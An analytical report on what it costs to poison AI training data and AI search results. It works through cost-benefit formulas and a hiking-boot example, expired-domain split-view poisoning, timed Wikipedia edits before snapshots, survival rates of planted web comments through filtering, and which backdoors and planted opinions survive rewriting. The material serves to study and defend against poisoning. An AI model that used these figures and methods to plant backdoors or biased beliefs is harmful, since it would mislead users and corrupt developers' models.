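# The economics of influencing AI systems through cheap content edits

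## How outside content reaches AI answers, and how to count the cost of changing it

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generate answers with language models, and much of what goes into those answers comes from web pages. Developers train the models on trillions of words, a large part of them copied from the public web. Many of the systems also search the web when a user asks a question and compose an answer from the pages they find. An attack surface is a place where someone can put text that an AI system will later read, and almost anyone can use one by publishing a page, leaving a comment, editing a wiki or buying an expired domain.

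Outside content can reach AI answers by the training route, where a model learns from it before release, or by the retrieval route, where a system looks it up while answering. The same page can work by both routes, but the cost, the waiting time and the odds of success are very different.

### The training route

Training data collection begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a foundation that gives away its copies of the web, publishes a new archive roughly every month; the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. Large developers use these archives and also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl text among the model's sources and dates the company's own crawling to between about March 2013 and May 2026.

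OpenAI discloses that it filters and deduplicates this material, but not how much survives. The best worked example of how much survives is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published every step. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 104 Common Crawl archives spanning 2013 to 2024. Stripping out code and page layout left the plain text of 252.6 billion documents. Filters then removed documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.7 billion. Removing duplicates cut the pool to 9.7 billion. For a new page with original text, the 15% or so that passed the filters is a better guide to the chance of survival than the 4% left at the end, because deduplication mostly removed extra copies of pages that stayed in.

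A classifier then scored the web text for quality. The team dropped the lowest 40% within each topic and repeated the best text up to seven times. A planted sentence can therefore be repeated several times if its page scores well, but is dropped if the page is spammy.

Pretraining comes next. It gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The larger Olmo 3 model went through 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in about six weeks. Each page leaves only a small change spread across the weights, so the model contains no separate copy of the page that anyone could find and delete.

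Finally, developers tune the model on example conversations, and on comparisons of better and worse answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. This instruction tuning weakens the effect of planted content but does not reliably remove it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data produced effects that survived tuning for every kind of attack except jailbreaking, which aims to make the model comply with harmful requests. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues also found traces of a planted preference after tuning, though the larger of their models kept proportionally less of it. All of those models were tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

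### The retrieval route

AI search systems retrieve web pages and write one answer from them, usually with citations. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question as search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking component scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes an answer from the passages that remain.

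Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed these steps in ChatGPT by recording the data stream sent with each response. With GPT-5.5 Instant, an average answer involved 1.45 search queries, about 23 candidate pages and 6.5 cited pages. In 1,600 runs, ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words. On Chinese questions, about 70% of runs searched only in English, so someone who plants pages in Chinese may fail to reach most Chinese readers.

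Identical requests also bring back different pages. When Jiang and colleagues repeated each question 20 times, 44.5% of the candidate pages appeared in only one run, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. Someone who plants a page should therefore expect it to influence some of the answers to a question, but rarely all of them.

Whether an AI cites a page seems to depend far more on whether the page appears in its search results than on how the page is built. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days. When they replayed the questions, ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, against 2.8% for measurable features of the pages. These figures are associations, not experimental results.

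The same data show that the two routes interact, because what a model learned in training affects what it looks up. ChatGPT (in this case a small model, GPT-5.4 nano) included brands it already knew in its search queries, and 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page.

### Where the routes part

The most obvious difference is delay. Liu and colleagues' test posts took between 24 hours and a little over five days to appear on the platforms that cited them. GPT-6 Astra went on the European market on 3 September 2026, about three months after OpenAI's crawl ended. Anthropic's documentation page for Claude Fable 5.1 lists June 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 1 September as its release date. Gaps of two or three months are close to the minimum. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023, more than two and a half years before the model came out.

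Changes to training data can last longer than changes to retrieved pages. Chen and Koudas compared how often engines cited a website's pages in successive two-week windows. Counts two weeks apart shared 40% of their variation for ChatGPT and 47% for Gemini; counts ten weeks apart shared 14% and 29%. An attacker who targets retrieval and does nothing further should probably expect the effect to last weeks. Content in the weights lasts as long as the model stays in service, and Anthropic plans to keep Claude Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027. The content may outlast the model, because a page in an archived crawl can enter one model after another, and Ettinger and colleagues trained on crawls more than a decade old.

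Shared archives also let a single edit reach the training data of several AI developers. OpenAI, the Allen Institute and anyone else can download the same Common Crawl capture. AI search platforms have much less overlap in the sources they cite. Liu and colleagues compared the 20 domains that each of ten platforms cited most and found a mean overlap of 0.201, where 1 means identical lists. A page on a widely cited site can still reach several platforms, but an attacker cannot count on it.

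A website can delete a bad page, and the operator of an AI search can block the site, so later search answers need not contain the bad content. Deleting the page does not change a model that has already trained on it, and Graf and colleagues note that the remedy may be to retrain from scratch. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days and would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices for the chips, and the leading commercial models are far more expensive. A correction only partly helps future models, since old archives keep the old text. However, when the Olmo 3 team's software matched near-identical documents, the team kept the most recent version, which gives a corrected page some chance of replacing the bad one.

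### Poisoning, backdoors and planted beliefs

Poisoning means putting content into training data or a searchable collection to change a system's output. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for attacks on training. The broader definition is more useful for comparing costs, because one person may use a single page to target both training data and a searchable collection.

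A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, which makes it hard to notice. Belief manipulation is poisoning meant to shift a model's ordinary answers on a subject, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested it with text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus.

Ordinary users do not type triggers, so a backdoor is mostly useful to an attacker who can supply the trigger, while belief manipulation affects anyone who asks about the topic. The well-known result that about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor does not show that 250 documents would change what a model tells the public about a company.

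Not every attempt to influence AI answers is dishonest. Generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing content so that AI search will cite or repeat it, ranges from ordinary publicity to fabrication. The cost is calculated the same way for both, except that the penalties differ.

### Cost and benefit

The cost of an attempt, by either route, is

C = F + (n/q)·u + expected penalty

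F is the fixed cost of setting up accounts, writing software, and finding out which sites are worth using. The variable n is the number of items that must get in, q is the chance that any one item gets in, and u is the cost of placing one item. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the loss that would follow, whether from a fine, a ban, or a ruined reputation.

The middle term follows Graf and colleagues, who point out that getting n documents into the final training set takes about n/q attempted placements, where q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. On the training route, they treat q as the product of three chances: that the page accepts outside content, that the crawl and text extraction capture it, and that it passes the filters. If q is 1%, an attacker who wants 100 documents included needs 10,000 attempts. That many attempts would yield 100 documents on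 average, so about half of such campaigns would fall somewhat short. The formula also assumes that items succeed or fail independently, but a filter that catches wording they all share would reject them together.

When content reaches answers through retrieval, q is the chance that a page enters the pool from which the system picks its sources. Variation between runs should be accounted for when estimating the benefit.

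Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, describe the marginal cost of generating text as near zero, so u is mainly the cost of getting the text onto somebody else's site. Known prices are low. By one estimate, $60 buys a foothold in a web-scale dataset, and a GEO vendor charged $14 for 13 posts.

The benefit is

B = V·N·s·T

V is the value to the attacker of one changed answer. For an attacker with no commercial motive, V is the most they would pay for that change. N is the number of relevant questions per day across all the systems the content reaches, s is the share of those answers that change, and T is the number of days the effect lasts. An attack is worthwhile for the attacker when B exceeds C.

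Delay has no separate symbol, but it can reduce V to zero. For example, an answer about a candidate is worth nothing to a campaign after the polls close. Delay alone therefore rules out the training route for anything urgent.

Take a seller of hiking boots who wants AI systems to recommend its boots. Every figure in this table is invented.

| Term | Retrieval route | Training route |
|---|---|---|
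| Fixed cost F | $200 | $5,000 |
| Items needed n | 5 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting in q | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Cost per placement u | $10 | $0.01 |
| Placement cost (n/q)·u | $100 | $10,000 |
| Expected penalty | 1% of $10,000 = $100 | 1% of $500,000 = $5,000 |
| **Total cost C** | **$400** | **$20,000** |
| Value of a changed answer V | $2 | $2 |
| Questions per day N | 100 (one system) | 500 (five systems) |
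| Share changed s | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Days T | 30 | 365 |
| **Benefit B** | **$600** | **$14,600** |

On the retrieval route, the seller makes a $200 profit. Placement is only a quarter of the cost, so doubling the price of a post would not stop the scheme. Shortening the post's life to less than 20 days would, because the seller would then lose money. Better detection would also stop it, since the profit disappears once the chance of getting caught reaches 3%.

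The training attempt loses $5,400, largely because q, the share of items that get through, is so low. At one in a thousand, the seller needs a million attempts, which cost $10,000 even at a cent each. If the seller found a kind of site where one in a hundred got through, placement would cost $1,000 and the attack would make a profit. The training attacker also takes a risk that the formula leaves out, which is spending all the money months before learning whether the attack worked. The retrieval attacker can buy a few posts, check the answers and stop if the posts aren't working.

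N affects B but not C. If people ask AI systems ten times as many boot questions, both versions are very profitable, at no extra cost to the seller. Defenders can raise C or reduce s and T, but a growing audience counteracts both measures.

### Who would pay

Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to reach a model's users from those who want to damage the model itself. To understand the economics, it helps to divide attackers by motive. The analysis below is based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements.

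- A seller gains the profit on a sale times the chance that a recommendation leads to one, and has a business name that rivals, platforms and regulators can pursue.
- A fraudster can take thousands of dollars from one misdirected victim, and faces prison if caught but usually hides well enough to make that unlikely.
- A state puts a value on shifts in opinion that no market would price, and risks little beyond exposure and diplomatic trouble.
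- An activist is paid in conviction, so V may be high without any income behind it, and the likeliest penalty is embarrassment to the cause.
- A prankster gets an afternoon's amusement and risks perhaps a banned account, so even a small rise in u is enough to end the attempt.

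## Measuring the price of access: expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that $60 is enough to control a small part of a web-scale dataset. Most earlier research on poisoning studied how much damage an attacker could do if they could already change the training data. Carlini's team asked whether an outsider could get anything into a dataset, and at what price. They priced domains, logged requests and studied the history of Wikipedia edits, but never altered data that anyone else would train on. A 2024 revision updated the prices and added three newer datasets.

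"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes two cheap ways to tamper with AI training data. An attacker can buy expired domains that image datasets still link to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot is taken.

### Why a list of addresses is exposed

Most large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of images. LAION-400M, an open dataset from 2021, lists 408 million addresses, each with a caption that software took from the surrounding page. To train on it, a developer runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever the address returns. Publishers distribute lists because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems.

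When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the content at those addresses can change after the list is published. Domain names are leased for short terms, and once the owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and choose what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call changing the content in this way split-view poisoning, because later downloaders get different content from what was there when the dataset was listed. The new owner does not need to know when the next download will happen, since they control the content for as long as they hold the lease. Lapsed names already have a market for other reasons, and fraudsters take over the domains of closed shops.

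To count the exposed images, the team looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They treated a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record, and as buyable only if a registrar also listed it for sale. This excludes domains held by speculators, which tend to be slow and expensive to buy. The team then ranked the domains by images per dollar to work out how much of a dataset a buyer could control with a given budget.

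| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | no figure |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
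| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The last two columns are lower bounds. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way. That day, 0.1% of its images were hosted on expired domains that would have cost less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the domains expired before they finished.

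The percentages are misleading if the attacker needs a certain number of images, because they make small datasets look like the best targets. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, $1,000 buys only about 190 images, at roughly $5 each.

### What an image costs

According to the paper, less than $60 a year is enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset. This is probably a little too strong. The caption to the price chart qualifies the claim with "often", and the table lists only "at least 0.01%" of LAION-2B-en for a budget of $1,000, which would be odd if $60 bought nearly as much. The claim is safest for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, the two datasets in the abstract.

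Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images, costs $60 a year, roughly 0.15 cents per image. The price per image then rises, because a sensible buyer starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. A budget of $1,000 controls 0.05%, or 204,000 images. After the first $60, the remaining $940 buys about 163,000 images at an average of 0.58 cents each, nearly four times the initial price.

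In the original version of the study, Carlini and colleagues found that $10,000 would buy control of 0.06% of LAION-400M. Taken at face value, the last $9,000 buys only another 40,800 images, at about 22 cents each. That figure is very rough, because the two budgets are based on prices from different years and rounding alone could put it off by a factor of two. Still, the cheap domains seem to run out at around $1,000. Nobody could buy even 1% of the dataset this way, because expired domains host only 0.71% of it.

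A lapsed domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check, the team bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering every image request with a "not found" error. The domains received about 15 million requests a month. The team counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even by this strict test, they recorded over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

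At ten downloads a month, $60 worth of LAION-400M domains would reach about 120 downloads in a year, or 50 cents per download. It is unclear how many of the people who downloaded the dataset went on to train a model, or whether anybody used the models.

### Whether the images would change a model

Carlini and colleagues then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They swapped some of the images and then trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. An attacker could not edit the captions, which are part of the published list, so they chose lapsed domains whose images already had suitable captions.

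In one test, the researchers tried to make the model misclassify a picture, for example by labeling something unrelated as an apple. For each of ten labels, they found 1,000 captions containing the word and replaced the images with the same unrelated picture. Those 1,000 images make up 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of the share an attacker could control for $60. The attack worked for six of the ten labels.

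In the other test, the team tried to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as pornographic or otherwise unsafe. The filter came with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and relied on a CLIP model. The team again used ten pictures, with 1,000 poisoned images for each. The paper gives the success rate as above 90% in one place and as 90% in another, so at least nine of the ten pictures triggered the filter.

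These are small samples from a single training run, but they are strong evidence that a tiny share of the data can be enough. They also indicate the price better than the $60 figure does. For each test, the team limited the total cost of the domains to $1,000, so a target cost up to $100 and a successful misclassification up to about $167. The images cost as much as 10 cents each, compared with 0.15 cents for the cheapest ones in the dataset, because an attacker with a particular aim has to pay for suitable captions.

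To check whether someone had already done this, the team searched for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different images. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement in response to every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, and the team inspected only a few thousand of those, so they could have missed a small attack. The search is decent evidence that the method was not in wide use before August 2022, when the LAION-400M data ends. It provides no evidence about later use, including after the paper publicised the idea six months later.

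Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the study, said in Fast Company Middle East's *You can poison AI datasets for just $60, a new study shows* that the team was "kind of wondering why" such poisoning hadn't happened.

### What $60 does not buy

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, offered a possible explanation in the same article. He doubted that there were "many practical use cases for nefarious actors". An attacker would have to find the right expired addresses, buy the domains and prepare material in the right format. Togelius thought the effort would probably outweigh the benefit.

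He is right that $60 is not the price of an attack, because it covers only the placements. His objection concerns F, the fixed cost in the cost formula. If a programmer spent a week on the job and charged $4,000 (an invented figure), labour would make up more than 98% of the total, and the price of domains would barely affect it.

I would not expect that labour to stop a determined attacker, though.

 

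Software can do most of the searching. Carlini's team limited itself to 500 lookups a second, and at that rate checking LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains once takes about three hours. Preparing the material was also easy in the simulation, which repeated a single picture 1,000 times for each target. An attacker with many targets would spread the fixed cost over all of them.

The objection's point about benefits is harder to answer. A business might gain something if a filter blocked a rival's product photos, but the study did not estimate the value of any such outcome. Misleading one image model may not be worth $4,000 to many people, and the lack of known cases fits that view.

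The price also doesn't cover most of the text that language models learn from. Common Crawl stores the words it captures, so someone who buys a domain afterwards cannot alter an existing archive. The buyer can publish new text for the next crawl, but that text has to pass filtering, like any other page or a comment planted on someone else's website. Some models that read both text and images are still exposed, because OBELISC and MMC4, two of the datasets in the 2024 revision, contain both.

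Private crawls are also harder to target. LAION's list is public, so anyone can see which of its domains have lapsed. A company that crawls for itself can keep its list private, and if it stores what it collects, a domain's new owner can't affect that data until the crawler returns. New owners also can't alter copies of a public dataset that developers downloaded before the domains changed hands.

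### Editing Wikipedia before the copy

Editing Wikipedia costs nothing, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Of the edits they eventually reverted, about half lasted less than five minutes and a tenth lasted more than a day. An edit can influence AI search, which can read the live page, only until volunteers revert it. Training data is different because developers often use the complete copies of Wikipedia that its non-profit host, the Wikimedia Foundation, offers for download.

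Snapshot frontrunning means editing a site just before someone copies it for a dataset, so that the copy keeps the edit even if editors soon revert it. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation copied it twice a month, and vandalism lasted 2.5 hours on average. A randomly timed edit would therefore have to fall within about 5 of the month's 730 hours to be copied, a 0.7% chance.

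However, software copied the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict roughly when it would reach a particular article. An edit made shortly before that time had to survive for minutes or hours instead of days. It could still fail if it came after the software had copied the article, or so early that a volunteer reverted it first.

The team balanced these two risks using 18 months of past edits and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the copy. In the cost formula, q is 0.065, about nine times the chance for a random edit. The true figure may well be higher, because the team made pessimistic assumptions about timing. They thought an attacker could actually get within an hour of the right moment on average, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. Either way, the paper's claim that its attacks "guarantee" inclusion fits the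 domain purchases much better than the Wikipedia edits.

The estimate assumes that nothing else stops the attacker. The paper acknowledges that Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses, so nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. To get 100 altered articles into a snapshot, an attacker would need to make about 1,540 edits within a day or so, and an early ban would stop the rest. The estimate also uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight. On the other hand, it allows only one attempt per article, and someone interested in a single article could try again after a reversion.

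Some later accounts overstate this estimate. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, says attackers can poison 6%–7% of Wikipedia's tokens. The original figure refers to articles, and an article with one false sentence counts as poisoned. The memorandum also lists the study among "real-world" poisoning cases, although Carlini's team made no edits.

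For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 other editions the team analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between copies, which makes the timing easier to predict. The method gives very cautious estimates for editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, so the lowest figures may understate the risk. Datasets in many languages tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

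The 6.5% also doesn't account for uncertainty about which snapshot a developer will use. Volunteers usually remove a malicious edit before the next snapshot, and a developer may train on only one, which outsiders cannot identify in advance. Olmo 3 used the March 2023 snapshot, so a false sentence that appeared only in the April snapshot would have missed that model. The owner of a lapsed domain can avoid this problem by continuing to serve the same image to every downloader.

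Models also don't get all their Wikipedia text from the official copies. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, suggests that they may more often get it through larger collections such as Common Crawl. In that case the timing of the official copy doesn't matter, and the attacker would have to predict when a different crawler would visit.

### What the defences cost

Dataset publishers can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. The downloading program recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. This works very well against swapped images if the publisher computed the hashes before the swap.

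Strict hash checking also rejects images that websites have changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing them or saving them in another format. Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M's original images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Strict checking would discard 62% of the surviving images to block a very small number of malicious ones. A looser type of hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

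After the team contacted the publishers, six datasets began to supply hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION's larger collection. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Both measures let the person downloading decide whether to check, and that person loses data by checking and may not notice any benefit. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but most of the popular programs for downloading them did not check them.

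Reviewers for the conference that published the revised paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The authors replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked such checks. They seem to be right, at least on the practical question. The three datasets they added in the revision all came out after the first version of the paper, and none included hashes.

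Protecting Wikipedia's copies would be much cheaper. If the foundation copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit to a particular moment, and the team estimated that 89.5% of articles would escape a malicious edit. Alternatively, the foundation could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The delay would hardly matter to a developer who may train on the copy months later. Neither measure would do much about subtle falsehoods or articles that few people watch.

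### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The foundation has since changed how it produces the copies, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a January 2026 decision to stop the mid-month copies and publish a new type of export alongside the old one. This gives an attacker half as many opportunities a year, but a well-timed edit is no less likely to succeed.

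The new exports could make more of a difference. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a system, meant to be more dependable, that builds them from a central store of page histories. The store takes in recent edits from a live feed and then checks for gaps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The 6.5% estimate relied on the speed of the old copying software, so it does not apply to these files. They may be harder or easier to target, depending on how the system chooses which version of each article to export.

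The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now recommends the new exports and marks the old XML copies as deprecated. But the engineers said in January that they had no plan to remove the old job that produces a file of articles without their full edit histories. Developers who want encyclopedia text for training could easily keep using that file, which comes from the older process that Carlini's team studied.

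The new exports also come with SHA-256 checksums, the same kind of hash that the team recommended for images. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains that the checksums are for verifying the files. A developer can use them to confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published, but the checksum will still match if an article contained a false sentence when Wikimedia exported it.

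## Measuring survival: how much planted text gets through data cleaning

Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots expose small, well-known parts of the training data. Most of the text in a large corpus comes from ordinary web pages, some of which allow public comments. Graf and colleagues used their method, HalfLife, to estimate how often a comment left on such a page would end up in a finished training set. This inclusion probability is the q in the cost formula for the training route.

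For comments, the three chances that make up q are:

P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each chance applies only to the pages that got through the step before.

### From the comment box to the corpus

The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for the code that comment systems leave in a page, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They simulated planting comments because posting test messages on real websites could have harmed the people who run and read those sites. They took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the program that the Olmo 3 team used to turn web pages into plain text, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived.

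The last step was the set of filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language check | 40.4% | 0.28% |
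| Quality score | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The separate steps multiply to 0.13%, which is a better figure than the 0.15% in the paper's introduction. The introduction doesn't explain the difference.

The filters judge whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page it sits on. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

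Removing duplicate documents made no difference either. The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) also removed repeated passages within documents. The simulation left this step out, but the team applied it only to long passages, and an average test comment would have been too short to be removed.

### How many comments an attacker would need

Graf and colleagues assumed the attacker needs to plant 250 documents, which can be enough to create a backdoor. If 0.13% of attempts on random pages succeed, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes about 190,000 attempts. But 96.6% of those pages have no comments, and software can skip them almost for free. On the remaining pages, the chance of inclusion is about 4% (71.9% × 5.5%), so the attacker needs to post about 6,300 comments.

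The larger number is how much of the web someone would have to search, and the smaller one is how much they would have to write. The cost formula uses the smaller number, because the expense and the risk of a ban come from posting. At one cent per comment, the made-up price from the hiking-boot example, 6,300 comments cost $63. The paper summarizes the burden as between 100,000 and a million pages, which makes the attack look more laborious than its figures imply.

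If 4% of comments survived data cleaning, the boot seller would need to post about 25,000, at a cost of $250, to get 1,000 documents through, and the training attack would make a profit. With the other invented figures unchanged, websites would have to block or delete about 95% of the comments to make the attack unprofitable again.

### A larger target than Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison understates how exposed comment pages are, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before any cleaning, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents after most of the cleaning (6.67 million out of 9.97 billion). By Ettinger and colleagues' figures, the filters remove roughly nine in ten crawled pages, so someone who commented on every page with comments would end up in something like 1.5% of the remaining documents.

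Two corrections narrow the gap. Wikipedia makes up a higher share of the final training mix (0.11% of documents) than of the larger pool. And a page with comments may not let everyone post new ones. In a separate sample, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages, or 23%, had forms that required no account. Applying that share to the 1.5% lowers it to about 0.3%, still three times Wikipedia's share of the final mix.

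These figures are upper limits. Reaching even the lower one in an archive the size of Common Crawl's latest would take about 17 million comments, and someone would notice that many. But the figures show that an attacker who needs a few hundred documents can choose from a very large number of pages run by many different owners. On Wikipedia, a single community of volunteers watches for vandalism.

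### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues applied HalfLife to programmatic advertisements and found that they are practically unusable for planting text. Ads seem like an easier method because automated auctions place them on other people's pages without the site owner approving each one.

Common Crawl saves a page without running its scripts, and most ads appear only after a script runs. The team examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text ads. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders meant to be filled through an ad auction.

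Some crawlers run scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Three quarters of the ad slots then filled with frames from other sites, which the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. Two thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google generates when no ad fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

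With q at or near zero, no budget is large enough. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which publishers approve individually. Those would presumably reach a crawler like any other article, but at a much higher price per item.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now use a language model to rephrase web text before training on it, hoping to turn messy pages into clean prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. For each of four kinds of attack, they took 257 to 310 poisoned pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

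Crude attacks rarely survived rewriting. Random character strings, meant to make a model produce nonsense, survived in 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetitions, meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%. For jailbreaks, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages but the trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%, so most of the backdoors would have no working trigger.

Planted opinions survived much more often. A claim that one company's products were better than another's remained in 65.3% of the rewritten pages. This is expected because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, and an opinion doesn't depend on unusual wording. At that survival rate, an attacker would need about 9,700 comments instead of 6,300, an increase that would deter few attackers. The test used one model and one prompt that asked only for better English, so a model told to check claims might remove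 more.

### How far the estimate carries

The largest uncertainty is how many planted comments sites block or delete before the crawler arrives. The simulation started from comments already on the page, so they had already got past any spam filter and moderator. Graf and colleagues did post automated comments on their own test sites running WordPress, the most common publishing software, but those sites used default settings and nobody was trying to stop them. If real sites block or delete nine comments in ten, the attacker needs to post 63,000. Deleting a comment after it has been crawled can also help keep it out of the training data, since a newer capture without the comment may replace the older one during deduplication.

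The estimate also describes one open set of filters. The large AI companies' private crawlers and filters may behave differently, and even publicly described pipelines differ a good deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from 245 billion raw pages, partly from commercial suppliers, with separate filters for each subject and no quality classifier for mathematics pages.

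The choice of text extractor also affects which pages survive. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same pages through three extraction programs and then through identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. Combining all three, with slightly looser quality thresholds for two of them, yielded up to 71% more text. If comment pages gained in proportion, the 0.13% would rise to about 0.2%.

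Extractors also differ in how they treat comments. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents an extractor built around a small language model, and the rules for its human-labelled test pages count user comments as main content. Better extraction of this kind could raise the estimate by at most 39%, because the older program already captures 71.9% of comments. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a German academic corpus built with comments switched off during extraction, which should bring the inclusion probability close to zero wherever the software recognises a comment section.

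Looser filtering would matter more than any of this. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models above about 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text once they had trained long enough. Without the filters, 2.4% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into training, 18 times the current estimate.

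Developers are unlikely to stop filtering entirely any time soon. Mohri and colleagues project that the unfiltered version of a full-sized archive could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a million times what the larger Olmo 3 needed for pretraining. It is more plausible that developers will relax some filters, and dropping the quality score alone would about double the probability that planted text is included. The result from Mohri and colleagues also concerns accidental junk. They acknowledge that someone could construct harmful data, such as false statements that look exactly like good text, but say they did not find much of it in Common Crawl.

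### Defences and who would pay for them

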